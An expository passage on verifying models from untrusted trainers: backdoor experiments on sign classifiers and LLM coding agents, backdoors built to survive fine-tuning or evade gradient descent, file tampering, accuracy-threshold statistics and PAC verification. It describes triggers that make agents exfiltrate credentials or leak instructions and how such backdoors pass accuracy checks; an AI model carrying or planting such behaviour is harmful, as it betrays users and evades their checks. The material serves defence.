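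| 20 | 68.3 | −4.4 | 45.1 | −25.1 |
| 30 | 65.3 | −7.4 | 40.5 | −29.7 |
| 50 | 62.4 | −10.3 | 34.3 | −35.9 |
| 70 | 60.8 | −11.9 | 32.8 | −37.4 |
| 100 | 59.4 | −13.3 | 30.8 | −39.4 |

Strengthening the backdoor here lowers clean accuracy, so the user's threshold limits how strong the trainer can make it. A user who knew that an honestly trained model reaches 72.7 per cent, and insisted on that figure, would reject every version except the first, which does the least damage.

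How well the limit works depends on how accurately she knows that figure. If she sets the threshold at 71, the version with $k=10$ also passes, and the damage on triggered signs more than doubles, from 8.6 to 20.5 points. If she sets it at 68, she also accepts the version with $k=20$. A user who has never seen an honest network read Swedish signs could easily think 68 per cent is a reasonable score for this data.

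Gu and colleagues highlight the version with $k=20$ and report that it lowers clean accuracy by 3 per cent. In their tables, its clean accuracy is 4.4 points below the honest network's and 6.6 points below that of the $k=1$ version. The headline result in their abstract, a 25 per cent drop when the trigger is present, also comes from this version. It is the difference between the honest network's accuracy on triggered signs (70.2 per cent) and the backdoored network's (45.1 per cent). A reader of the abstract could attribute the drop to an ordinary backdoor that passes every check, but the strengthened network that produced it would fail a well-informed check.

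### A network that gradient descent cannot change

The user in this experiment left most of the network unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in one setting, even running gradient descent on the whole network does not in any way disturb a backdoor that the user cannot find.

They write $\mathbf{w}$ for the parameters of a network and $\ell$ for a loss function, and call the network $\ell$-persistent if

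$$\nabla\ell(\mathbf{w})=0$$

The symbol on the left is the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. A step of gradient descent replaces $\mathbf{w}$ with $\mathbf{w}-\eta\nabla\ell(\mathbf{w})$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the gradient is zero, this step and all later steps leave $\mathbf{w}$ unchanged.

They prove that for any network $N$ with $d$ layers, there is a network $N'$ with $d+1$ layers that gives the same answer as $N$ on every input and is $\ell$-persistent for every loss function $\ell$. $N'$ is larger than $N$ by at most a constant factor, and the time needed to produce it is proportional to the size of $N$. If $N$ has a backdoor, $N'$ has the same one, and the user can run gradient descent on any data without affecting it. The proof uses redundancy to ensure that changing any single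 parameter of $N'$, within a certain range, alters none of its answers, so every entry of the gradient is zero.

The extra layer is a drawback for the attacker because a user who specified the architecture when ordering the model can reject a network that has it. A user who downloads a model can object only if she already knows what the design should look like.

The proof is also restricted to units that output either 0 or 1. Practitioners avoid such units because small changes in the parameters don't change the output, so gradient descent can't train them. The theorem does not cover the smoother functions in the networks that people normally fine-tune.

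The theorem also fits transfer learning imperfectly. If gradient descent cannot change a network, the network cannot learn to read Swedish signs either, and the user would notice that her training had no effect. If she replaces the last layers, as in the experiment with Swedish signs, she removes the layer the proof depends on. The theorem is most relevant to a user who keeps the original task and runs a short clean-up.

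Goldwasser and colleagues give a looser argument that may apply more widely. If some parameters affect the output only when the trigger is present, gradient descent on the user's clean data will leave them roughly unchanged. This holds for many versions of one of their own constructions. They leave open whether it holds for their backdoors that stay hidden from a user who reads every parameter. In an ordinary network, the same parameters usually serve several functions, so the argument gives no firm prediction.

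### Measurements on open language models

Most recent experiments on this question use language models that anyone can download. Adapting another developer's model is common in industry. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cursor, whose coding model Composer 2 started out as Kimi K2.5. A language model's output is text both before and after adaptation, so the attacker can again decide in advance what the model should write, which he could not do with road signs.

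In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who knows nothing about the user's later training. They put backdoors into three small models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor was meant to make the model refuse to answer when the trigger was present. The simulated user then fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews. This is close to the best case for the user, because she happens to have clean data for the same task the attacker chose.

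Zhan and colleagues assume a slightly better-informed attacker, who knows the kind of task and the software around the model but has none of the user's data. They used three Qwen models as programming agents, which read code, run commands and edit files. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the target behaviour was a command that sends a credentials file to the attacker. The user fine-tuned each model with 3,000 updates on ordinary programming tasks.

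Both groups tested a simple backdoor and one the attacker built to survive fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs on which the model did what the attacker wanted.

| Study | Model | Simple backdoor, before | Simple backdoor, after | Built to last, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46 | 0 | 100 |
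| Cui and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87 | 4 | 100 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 21 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 74 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 37 |

Fine-tuning clearly weakens simple backdoors, though it removed only one of these six entirely. The user can rely on fine-tuning much less against an attacker who expects it. The two groups used different tasks and different attacks, so the gap between 100 per cent in the upper rows and 21 to 74 per cent in the lower ones may be weak evidence about the models.

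Further training did not always remove the backdoor. Cui and colleagues then trained their models on mathematics and programming, and the backdoor designed to persist still worked on 99 or 100 per cent of triggered inputs. Zhan and colleagues followed fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. In their main test, this changed the backdoors' success rates by at most two points. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the success rate of the simple backdoor in the largest model rose from 6 to 12 per cent, and the researchers cannot explain the rise. Each of these figures comes from 100 triggered cases, so a change of one or two points is only one or two cases.

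Whether a backdoor survives retraining depends heavily on how the user retrains the model. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studies models that reason in internal lists of numbers instead of written text. It reports nine fine-tuning runs, each with 25 passes through clean data. At the two lower learning rates, the backdoor still worked at least 99 per cent of the time. At the highest rate, it worked 33, 69 or 0 per cent of the time, depending on a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. Clean accuracy was 99 or 100 per cent in all nine runs, so a user who checked only accuracy could not have told which run had removed the backdoor.

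The user's wish to keep the model's old skills can also work against her. Cui and colleagues compared different ways of training one of their models on mathematics and programming. When the user trained on the new tasks alone, accuracy on film reviews dropped to 81 per cent and the backdoor's success rate to 67 per cent. When she mixed in some clean film reviews to preserve the old skill, accuracy recovered to 88 per cent and the backdoor's success rate to 100 per cent. The attacker had tied the backdoor to the old task, so training that preserved the task also preserved the backdoor.

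### Would the second check have caught them?

The Swedish experiment suggests that it can be useful to know what accuracy a clean model would reach, and some of these studies report it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and it makes the model reveal the operator's confidential instructions. After the user fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the attack still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy on news was 91.55 per cent, compared with 91.68 for a model that started from a clean download. A user who knew the clean model's accuracy would be unlikely to reject hers over a difference of 0.13 points.

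Cui and colleagues say that their persistent backdoor preserves accuracy on clean tasks, which is roughly right for two of their three models. After adaptation, the third scored 41.0 per cent on mathematics, while a model without a backdoor scored 58.9 per cent. A user who knew the score of the model without a backdoor would have rejected the backdoored one.

The largest model in the study by Zhan and colleagues is a more extreme case. The honest original solved 101 of 300 programming tasks. After the researchers inserted the simple backdoor, it solved 20, and the user's later training did not restore the lost ability. The user would not need an adapted honest model to notice the drop, because she could run the original for comparison, provided the attacker started from a well-known model that she can still download from its first publisher.

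With the two smaller models, the same comparison would have misled the user by making the backdoored versions look better. They solved 2.7 and 4.3 per cent of the 300 tasks, while the honest originals solved none. The main results don't include a score for an honest model given the same fine-tuning, which she would want for setting her threshold.

One experiment also casts doubt on testing a model before adapting it. *All-in-One* (2026) describes hidden behaviour in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that stays dormant until the user modifies the model. The attack did not target fine-tuning, but the researchers tested its effect. After training on programming examples, the behaviour was absent or rare, and it disappeared with more steps. After training on text from Wikipedia, it appeared within 100 steps, in 71 per cent of cases for one kind of attack and 93 per cent for another, and the rates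 were still high after 1,500 steps. Because the user's own training switched the behaviour on, testing the download beforehand would not have revealed it, even with the trigger. The researchers do not know which data have this effect.

### Where the file came from

In all of these attacks, the publisher is dishonest. But a user can also get a backdoored model from an honest publisher if someone replaces the file before it reaches her. Gu and colleagues studied this risk in 2017 by surveying the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of ready-trained models, with 39 entries. Anyone could edit its index page. Most entries led to a short description on GitHub, and the parameters were usually stored on another server. An attacker could therefore change the link in the index, break into the server, or swap the file in transit if the connection was not encrypted.

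The protection against the last two was a *hash*, a short string computed from the contents of a file. If the file changes, its hash almost certainly changes, so a user can compute the hash of her download and compare it with the published one. The survey found 22 descriptions with no hash. For one popular model, the published hash did not match the file. The model had 49 stars and 24 user comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues think the publisher had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, but a malicious replacement would have looked the same to those users.

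In the journal version, Gu and colleagues counted 44 models in the repository. Of 27 model descriptions, 20 included no hash. The repository's download program compared hashes, but it failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most people probably downloaded models by hand and skipped the comparison. The researchers also examined Keras, a popular software library that downloads models automatically. Keras stored a hash for each model but, because of a bug, never checked it. When the researchers replaced a stored hash with zeros, Keras still loaded the model. They reported the bug to the Keras developers.

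A hash doesn't protect against someone who can edit the description, because they can publish a backdoored file with a matching hash. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend digital signatures, which software distributors have long used. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who breaks into the server can replace the file but cannot produce the publisher's signature for the replacement.

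The user can check the signature to confirm who published the model and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher was honest. The transfer learning attack is defined with the publisher as the attacker, and he can sign his backdoored model like anyone else. A valid signature would prove only that the backdoor came from him, which may help to hold him responsible if somebody finds it.

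The same limit applies to models derived from other models. If a small publisher adapts a large company's model and signs the result, his signature covers only the file he released. The user still has to trust both him and the company, and she has to take his word for which model he started from unless he publishes evidence of it.

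## What passing the accuracy threshold proves, and what it leaves untested

A user who has checked a model's signature knows who published it, but her only evidence about what the model does is its accuracy on her validation set. Accepting the model because that accuracy reaches $a^*$ is a statistical test. The test can accept a model whose true accuracy is below $a^*$ or reject one whose true accuracy is above it, and it depends on assumptions that a malicious trainer may be able to break.

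### Where the threshold comes from

Gu and colleagues say the user can base $a^*$ on her knowledge or needs, a simpler model of her own, or a contract. None of these gives her $A_h$, the true accuracy of the honest model. If she sets the threshold below $A_h$, a malicious trainer can give up the difference, $A_h-a^*$, called the *slack*, and still expect to pass. If she sets it above $A_h$, she will reject most honest models.

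A threshold based on the user's needs can be above or below $A_h$. Suppose the bank's loan officers are right 85 per cent of the time, and the bank wants a model at least as good. If an honest model would reach 95 per cent, the slack is ten points. If the bank instead needs 97 per cent to make a profit, no honest trainer can meet the threshold.

A user who relies on her knowledge of the field will probably look at published scores, which may lead her to set the threshold too high. Developers sometimes test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. In a simulation for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points on a scale where the average model scored 1,200. Small differences between published scores also often mean little. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen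 (2026) examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on a public ranking of language models. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead lacked statistical support, even before any correction for private testing.

An honest trainer can usually reach a threshold set by a simpler model trained in-house, because he has more computing power and can use a larger network. For the same reason, the threshold is likely to be too low. It can still be too high if the user tried many simple models on her validation set and took the best score, since part of that score is luck.

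If the contract makes the trainer pay for missing the accuracy threshold, he has reason to argue for a low threshold, and he usually knows better than the user what accuracy an honestly trained model can achieve. If several trainers compete for the work, they may instead promise more accuracy than they can deliver.

### How far a score can move by chance

Let $p$ be the delivered model's true accuracy, meaning the probability that it classifies a new input correctly, and let $\hat p$ be its score on $n$ validation examples. Assume that the examples are independent random draws from the inputs the model will meet in use, and that the trainer knew nothing about them. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far luck can raise the score:

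$$\Pr[\hat p\ge p+\varepsilon]\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

If the user will tolerate a risk $\delta$ of being misled, she sets the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solves for the margin:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 examples, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a score of 90 per cent supports a true accuracy of at least about 86.1 per cent. The same score supports at least about 88.8 per cent with 10,000 examples, but only about 77.8 per cent with 100. The 95 per cent confidence level means that a user who always subtracts the margin will overstate a model's accuracy at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that a particular model is good, which also depends on how trustworthy the user's trainers are.

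Halving the margin of error takes four times as many examples. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a figure of 26,492 examples for a margin of one percentage point either way at 99 per cent confidence. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) describe a system that automatically tests each new version of a model. They found that even experienced engineers at large companies often did not know how large a test set they needed. They estimate that two to four engineers can label between 30,000 and 60,000 examples in a day, at two seconds each. That pace is plausible for road signs but not for loans, because the right answer may not be known for years.

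Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, which makes it pessimistic for a simple count of right answers. The exact probability that a model passes comes from the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr[\text{pass}]=\sum_{j\ge a^*n}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$$

The table gives this probability, in per cent, for a threshold of 90 per cent.

| True accuracy | Passes on 100 examples | Passes on 1,000 examples |
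|---|---|---|
| 86 | 16 | less than 0.1 |
| 88 | 33 | 3 |
| 90 | 58 | 53 |
| 92 | 82 | 99 |

If the user tests on 100 examples, she accepts a model whose true accuracy is two percentage points below her threshold a third of the time, and rejects one two points above it nearly a fifth of the time. Both errors are rare when she tests on 1,000 examples.

A model exactly at the threshold passes slightly more than half the time, because the rule compares $a^*$ with the raw score and leaves no margin. If the user wants 95 per cent confidence that the true accuracy is at least 90 per cent, she has to demand a higher score. She needs 916 right answers in 1,000 by the exact calculation, or 939 by Hoeffding's inequality. A model with a true accuracy of 92 per cent reaches 916 about 70 per cent of the time, but reaches 939 only about 1 per cent of the time. A user who relies on Hoeffding's inequality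 will therefore reject many good models.

Renggli and colleagues deal with doubtful scores by giving the test three outcomes: the condition holds, it fails, or there is too little data to tell. The user decides beforehand whether to accept or reject a model with the third outcome. When their users set a minimum accuracy to catch accidents, they mostly wanted to accept such models. When they required a new version to improve on the old one, they wanted to reject doubtful models. A user who suspects the trainer should also reject them.

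### Repeated submissions

These margins apply to a single submission. If the user rejects a model and lets the trainer try again, the trainer gets another chance to pass by luck.

The cost is modest if she tells him only that she rejected the model, and stops at the first one that passes. Renggli and colleagues explain why. Until a model passes, the trainer receives the same message every time, so he could have written down his whole sequence of submissions in advance. If he may try $k$ times, there are only $k$ models to consider, and none of them depends on the validation set. The user can allow each a risk of $\delta/k$, which keeps the total risk below $\delta$. The margin becomes

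$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 100 attempts, 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, it is 6.2 points, compared with 3.9 for one attempt.

The user still needs this correction when each attempt is tested on a fresh validation set. On 1,000 fresh examples, a model with a true accuracy of 88 per cent passes a 90 per cent threshold about 3 per cent of the time. If a trainer submitted that model 100 times, the chance of at least one pass would be above 90 per cent. On an unchanged set, the model would get the same score every time. The user has to limit the number of attempts in either case.

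The margin grows further if she keeps using the same set after accepting a model, for instance to check monthly updates. The trainer's next model can then depend on the pattern of passes and failures so far. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, analyse yes-or-no questions of this kind, such as whether a model's accuracy on the held-out data is at least a given value. Their method is to count the possible patterns of answers. If the user retires the set after $B$ passes or $k$ attempts, whichever comes first, the number of models the trainer might submit is at most

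$$N=\sum_{j=1}^{B}\binom{k}{j}$$

and $N$ replaces $k$ in the formula for the margin. The table shows the effect with 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$.

| Use of the validation set | Possible models | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 3.9 |
| Up to 100 attempts, stopping at the first pass | 100 | 6.2 |
| Up to 100 attempts, stopping at the fifth pass | about 79 million | 10.3 |
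| 100 attempts, never stopping | about $10^{30}$ | 19.0 |

Exact scores reveal much more than a pass or a failure. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) study the public rankings on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. They prove that a competitor who sees $k$ scores can raise his score above his true accuracy by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, without learning anything about the task. Going from one attempt to 100 multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by ten, whereas the margin for a user who only announces rejections grows by a factor of 1.6. The result holds as long as the reported scores are accurate to within $1/\sqrt n$, or about three percentage points for 1,000 examples, so rounding scores to whole percentages would not prevent it.

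An experiment by Dwork and colleagues shows how large the error can become even without bad intent. They generated data with random labels, so that no classifier could do better than 50 per cent. A simulated analyst used 10,000 held-out examples to check which of 10,000 attributes seemed related to the label, combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, and measured its accuracy on the same examples. The result was over 63 per cent. A single test on 10,000 examples not used to build the classifier would have had a margin of error of 1.2 points.

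*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the worst possible error from exact scores is smaller when there are many classes. The bank's loan decision has only two classes, approve and refuse, which is the worst case.

A user who wants to give some feedback can limit it. Blum and Hardt propose a method in which the organiser reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The worst-case error then grows only with a power of $\log k$. But *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) warns that the method may be vulnerable to a competitor with many accounts. A trainer who bids under several company names would be in the same position.

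Evidence from real competitions is more reassuring than the theory. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 Kaggle competitions in which people repeatedly tested their models on the same data. Scores on a separate test set, used only once, showed little sign of substantial overfitting. However, that separate set decided the final ranking, so competitors gained nothing lasting by inflating their scores on the reused data. A malicious trainer does gain from inflating the score, because the user relies on it when deciding whether to accept his model. Ordinary reuse of test data may do little harm, but a user who distrusts the trainer should assume the worst-case margin.

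The same correction applies if she tests models from several trainers, or several versions from one, and keeps the best. The correction is probably too cautious for similar models, which tend to get the same examples right by chance. In the scenarios Yang and Chen examined, 27 related versions required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. A trainer who chooses among his own versions using his own data does not inflate the user's score, because her examples played no part in his choice.

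### Examples the trainer has seen, and inputs the user has not

If the trainer obtains the validation set, he can train on it and the score proves nothing. A partial leak also matters. If he knows a share $f$ of the examples and gets all of those right, a model with true accuracy $p$ has an expected score of

$$f+(1-f)p$$

Suppose 200 of the bank's 1,000 applications also appear in the training data it sent. A model with a true accuracy of 88 per cent will score 90.4 per cent on average, and will probably pass a threshold of 90. The overlap can occur without dishonesty, for example if the bank's records contain duplicates and the bank split them at random.

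Testing can leak the validation set to the trainer. If the user can reach the model only through his servers, she has to send him every validation input. He doesn't receive the labels, but he may be able to work out many of them, so she should not treat the set as secret in a second round.

The formulas also assume that the validation set resembles the inputs the model will receive in use. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) evaluated models on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images rather than to overuse of the old test sets, because overuse should have hurt recent models most, and they lost less accuracy than older ones.

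These losses are several times larger than the sampling margin for 10,000 examples, and they occurred even though the researchers were trying to reproduce the original data. The bank is in a worse position because it may know whether a customer repaid only if it granted the loan, so its labelled examples leave out the people it turned down. Collecting more examples of the same kind narrows the sampling margin but does not correct this omission. If the model does worse in use than in the test, the user cannot easily tell whether the trainer cheated or the inputs changed.

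### Inputs too rare to affect the score

Suppose the user avoids all these problems. She has a sensible threshold and a large, secret and representative validation set. Let $q$ be the probability that an input from her data carries the trigger. Suppose the backdoored model gives the honest model's answer on every input without the trigger and a wrong answer on every input with it. It loses only those triggered inputs that the honest model would have got right, so its true accuracy $A_b$ satisfies

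$$A_b=A_h-\Pr[\text{triggered, and the honest model is right}]\ge A_h-q$$

A model's expected score equals its true accuracy. If the share of inputs that carry the trigger, $q$, is no larger than the slack $A_h-a^*$, then $A_b\ge a^*$ and the backdoored model passes in expectation. For example, if the honest model would reach 95 per cent and the threshold is 92 per cent, up to 3 per cent of all inputs can carry the trigger.

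An expected score above the threshold does not guarantee a pass, since either model can be unlucky. But the two models get identical scores on any validation set that contains no triggered input, which happens with probability $(1-q)^n$. The backdoor can therefore change the user's decision with a probability of at most

$$1-(1-q)^n\le nq$$

If a trigger appears in one input in 10,000 ($q=0.0001$), about 90 per cent of validation sets of 1,000 examples will contain no triggered input. If one does appear, it lowers the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, which changes the result only if the honest model would have passed by a single example.

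A larger validation set is of limited help in detecting a backdoor. The user needs about 30,000 examples to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one triggered input. A model with 95 per cent accuracy makes about 1,500 ordinary mistakes on that many examples, and she has no way to distinguish them from the one the trigger caused. The backdoor changes average accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, and she would need about 150 million examples to reduce the Hoeffding margin to that size.

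Even this calculation is too optimistic for the user, because it assumes that the trigger occurs in her data. An attacker who can insert the trigger when the model is in use does not need it to occur naturally. He can put a note on a sign, or an applicant who has paid him can type the right digits into a form. If he chooses a trigger that never appears in ordinary inputs, then $q=0$, the backdoored model is exactly as accurate as the honestly trained one, and no validation set of ordinary inputs, however large, can reveal the difference. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition of an undetectable backdoor similarly requires that triggered inputs make up a vanishing share of the user's data, because otherwise a drop in accuracy could reveal the backdoor.

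The damage once the model is in use depends on how often people insert the trigger. If 2 per cent of the bank's applicants bought the pattern, the model's accuracy could fall by up to 2 percentage points below the validation score. These mistakes would all be approvals of people the bank should have refused, and may cost it far more than the same number of ordinary errors.

Accuracy is an average, while the absence of a backdoor is a claim about every input. Suppose the user knows for certain that the model's error rate is at most $\varepsilon$. She can conclude that the model is right on a particular input only if that input makes up more than $\varepsilon$ of everything the model will see. This might hold for a device with only a few possible readings, but no single photograph or loan application is anywhere near that common.

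### What the threshold does achieve

The threshold is a good defence against carelessness. A trainer who uses the wrong labels, stops training far too early or returns a corrupted file will usually produce a model with visibly low accuracy. Renggli and colleagues report that their users set minimum-accuracy conditions to catch versions with obvious faults. The threshold also catches a dishonest trainer who saves money by delivering a much weaker model.

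It limits a malicious trainer too, though only in what he can do to ordinary inputs. If a model passes, then at confidence $1-\delta$ its true accuracy is at most

$$A_h-a^*+\varepsilon$$

below that of the honest model. With an honest accuracy of 95 per cent, a threshold of 92 and 1,000 examples, the limit is 6.9 points, of which 3.9 are the sampling margin. This limit matters for attacks that trade clean accuracy for a stronger backdoor, as in the experiment with Swedish signs.

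The threshold is most effective against an attacker who cannot insert the trigger and has to rely on inputs that occur naturally. He can't make the bank's model fail on a large group of applicants without losing too much accuracy, but a small group is still at risk. If 1.5 per cent of applications come from one district and the slack is 3 points, he can make the model refuse everyone from that district and still expect to pass. The model would lose less than 1.5 points of accuracy, because some of those refusals would have been correct.

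### Class thresholds, stress tests and fresh data

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class, or for each group the user cares about. Each threshold then limits the errors allowed within that group. If the bank checks the district separately, a model that refuses all the district's creditworthy applicants clearly fails.

The cost is that each group contains fewer examples. With $C$ groups and $n_c$ examples in group $c$, the user can divide her risk equally among them, which gives a margin of

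$$\varepsilon_c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(C/\delta)}{2n_c}}$$

Suppose 1,000 signs fall into three classes and 230 of them are speed-limit signs. The margin for that class is 9.4 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for the overall average. To reduce it to 3.9, the user needs about 1,370 examples of each class. She will also reject more honest models, because each model must now pass several checks. If an honest model has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of three checks, it can fail at least one of them up to 15 per cent of the time.

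The number of groups has only a logarithmic effect, so the shortage of examples is usually the main limit. The user also has to think of the right groups in advance. Setting a threshold for each class doesn't help against an inserted trigger, because a validation set of 1,000 ordinary stop signs contains no stop sign with a yellow note, and neither does a mixed set.

A stress test addresses that gap by adding inputs that an attacker might produce, such as signs with stickers, graffiti or missing corners. This raises the frequency of possible triggers. If a share $r$ of the user's stress-test inputs carries the real trigger, the probability that none of her $m$ inputs includes it is $(1-r)^m$. With $r$ at 1 per cent, 300 inputs give her a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once.

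Even if the user's tests include the trigger, she may not recognise the backdoor, because stickers cause some errors in honest networks too. A better test is to put the same sticker on many different signs. If the network classifies nearly all stop signs with one particular sticker as speed limits, while other stickers of the same size cause scattered mistakes, she has good reason to suspect a backdoor.

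This stress test works only if she guesses the sticker, or something close enough to set off the backdoor. If the trigger is one exact pattern of 20 black or white squares, there are more than a million patterns to try. The secret-key backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are even harder to find, because the trigger differs from one input to the next, so repeating a pattern on many inputs does not help her find the backdoor. She also has to keep her test stickers secret, since a trainer who knows them will choose another.

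Secret and fresh validation data restore the assumptions behind the sampling margin, but they do not change the limit on rare inputs. Renggli and colleagues recommend retiring a test set once a model has passed, after which the user can give it to the developer for further work. They also found that comparing a new version with the current one requires labels only for the inputs on which the two disagree. If they disagree on at most 10 per cent of inputs, about 2,200 labels are enough to measure the change in accuracy to within one percentage point at 99.99 per cent confidence.

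The user needs no labels to find where the two versions disagree, so she could run both on the inputs she meets in use, where triggers may occur. If the trainer added the backdoor in the update, triggered inputs would show up among the disagreements. Both versions would probably give the same wrong answer if the backdoor was there from the start.

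## Checking that a model is near the best possible: PAC verification

With a fixed threshold $a^*$, the user can check whether a model is good enough, but not whether she could have had a better one. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a seller who wants a million dollars for a model with 80 per cent accuracy on a validation set. The inputs may contain too little information for any model to do better, or the seller may have stopped training early when an honest run would have reached 92 per cent. A larger validation set would measure the model's accuracy more precisely, but the user still couldn't tell which explanation is right.

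To tell these cases apart, the user needs to know the best accuracy that anyone could have reached. The seller is better placed to find out, but she can't take his word for it. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, proposed a way to use his help without trusting him, called *PAC verification*. (Shafi Goldwasser also co-wrote the paper on undetectable backdoors, but the two papers are otherwise separate.)

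### The definition

"Best" means best within a *class* $\mathcal{H}$ of models that the user chooses, such as all rules that approve a loan when the credit score reaches some cut-off. The *loss* $L(h)$ of a model $h$ is here the probability that it misclassifies a new input, so 80 per cent accuracy is a loss of 0.2. $L(\mathcal{H})$ is the lowest loss that models in the class can achieve. The user also picks two tolerances, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. She accepts a model whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above $L(\mathcal{H})$, and she accepts a risk $\delta$ of failure. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where $\delta$ accounts for "probably" and $\varepsilon$ for "approximately".

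The user and the trainer each have labelled examples and may exchange messages. At the end she either rejects or has a model $h$. The protocol must meet two conditions, whatever the distribution of the examples. *Completeness* says that with an honest trainer, she ends up with a good model:

$$\Pr\big[h\neq\text{reject and }L(h)\le L(\mathcal{H})+\varepsilon\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

*Soundness* says that no trainer, even one with unlimited computing power, can make her accept a bad one, except with probability $\delta$:

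$$\Pr\big[h\neq\text{reject and }L(h)> L(\mathcal{H})+\varepsilon\big]\le\delta$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and $\delta$ is 0.05. If the best model in the class is right 82 per cent of the time, Shafer's seller can honestly deliver his 80 per cent model. If the best model is right 92 per cent of the time, the buyer will accept the 80 per cent model at most one time in 20.

PAC verification in effect sets the threshold just below the best possible accuracy, without the user having to know that accuracy in advance. It doesn't matter how the trainer found the model. If he followed the agreed procedure and it got stuck at a poor result, she should reject the model, even though a proof that he ran the procedure correctly would be valid.

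### When some model in the class is perfect

If the user knows that the lowest loss in the class is zero, meaning that some model makes no mistakes, she can set $a^*$ near 1 and test the delivered model without the trainer's help. A model with an error rate of 1 per cent gets all 299 of 299 independent examples right with probability $0.99^{299}$, which is just under 5 per cent. If the delivered model gets them all right, she can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1 per cent.

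This rule often rejects good but imperfect models. A model with an error rate of 0.5 per cent would fail 78 per cent of the time. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues use a looser test, which accepts a model that gets at most a fraction $0.9\,\varepsilon$ of the examples wrong. It needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and it still works if the best model in the class has a loss of up to $\varepsilon/2$.

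Neither test needs more examples for a larger class, but learning does. The usual measure of a class's size is its *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. A single credit-score cut-off has $d=1$, because no cut-off can approve the lower of two scores and refuse the higher. If a bank sets separate cut-offs for 100 groups of customers, $d$ is 100. Learning a model with loss at most $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples. Since $d$ can be arbitrarily large, there is no limit to how many more examples learning can need than checking.

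Researchers call this the *realizable* case. In the *agnostic* case, the user assumes nothing about the lowest loss. She can still measure $L(h)$ easily, but $L(\mathcal{H})$ depends on every model in the class. To learn a near-best model by herself, she would need on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. To use fewer, she needs evidence from the trainer that no model in the class does much better than his.

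### A certificate for credit-score cut-offs

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues work out such evidence for cut-offs on a line, which fit the bank example. Suppose 10 per cent of applicants score below 500 and would repay, and another 10 per cent score 500 or more and would default. A cut-off of 500 or higher wrongly refuses everyone in the first group, and a lower one wrongly approves everyone in the second. Every cut-off therefore has a loss of at least 10 per cent, and the bank can check the two shares on its own examples. The researchers call this kind of evidence a *certificate of loss*.

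The certificate is not tight. If the trainer delivers the cut-off of 500, it is wrong about both sets of people and has a loss of 20 per cent. The certificate proves only that no cut-off is more than 90 per cent accurate, and the delivered one is 80 per cent accurate. It may be the best available. But if nobody with a score below 500 would default, approving everyone would have a loss of just 10 per cent. The researchers prove that a certificate for half the lowest loss always exists, so their guarantee becomes

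$$L(h)\le 2L(\mathcal{H})+\varepsilon$$

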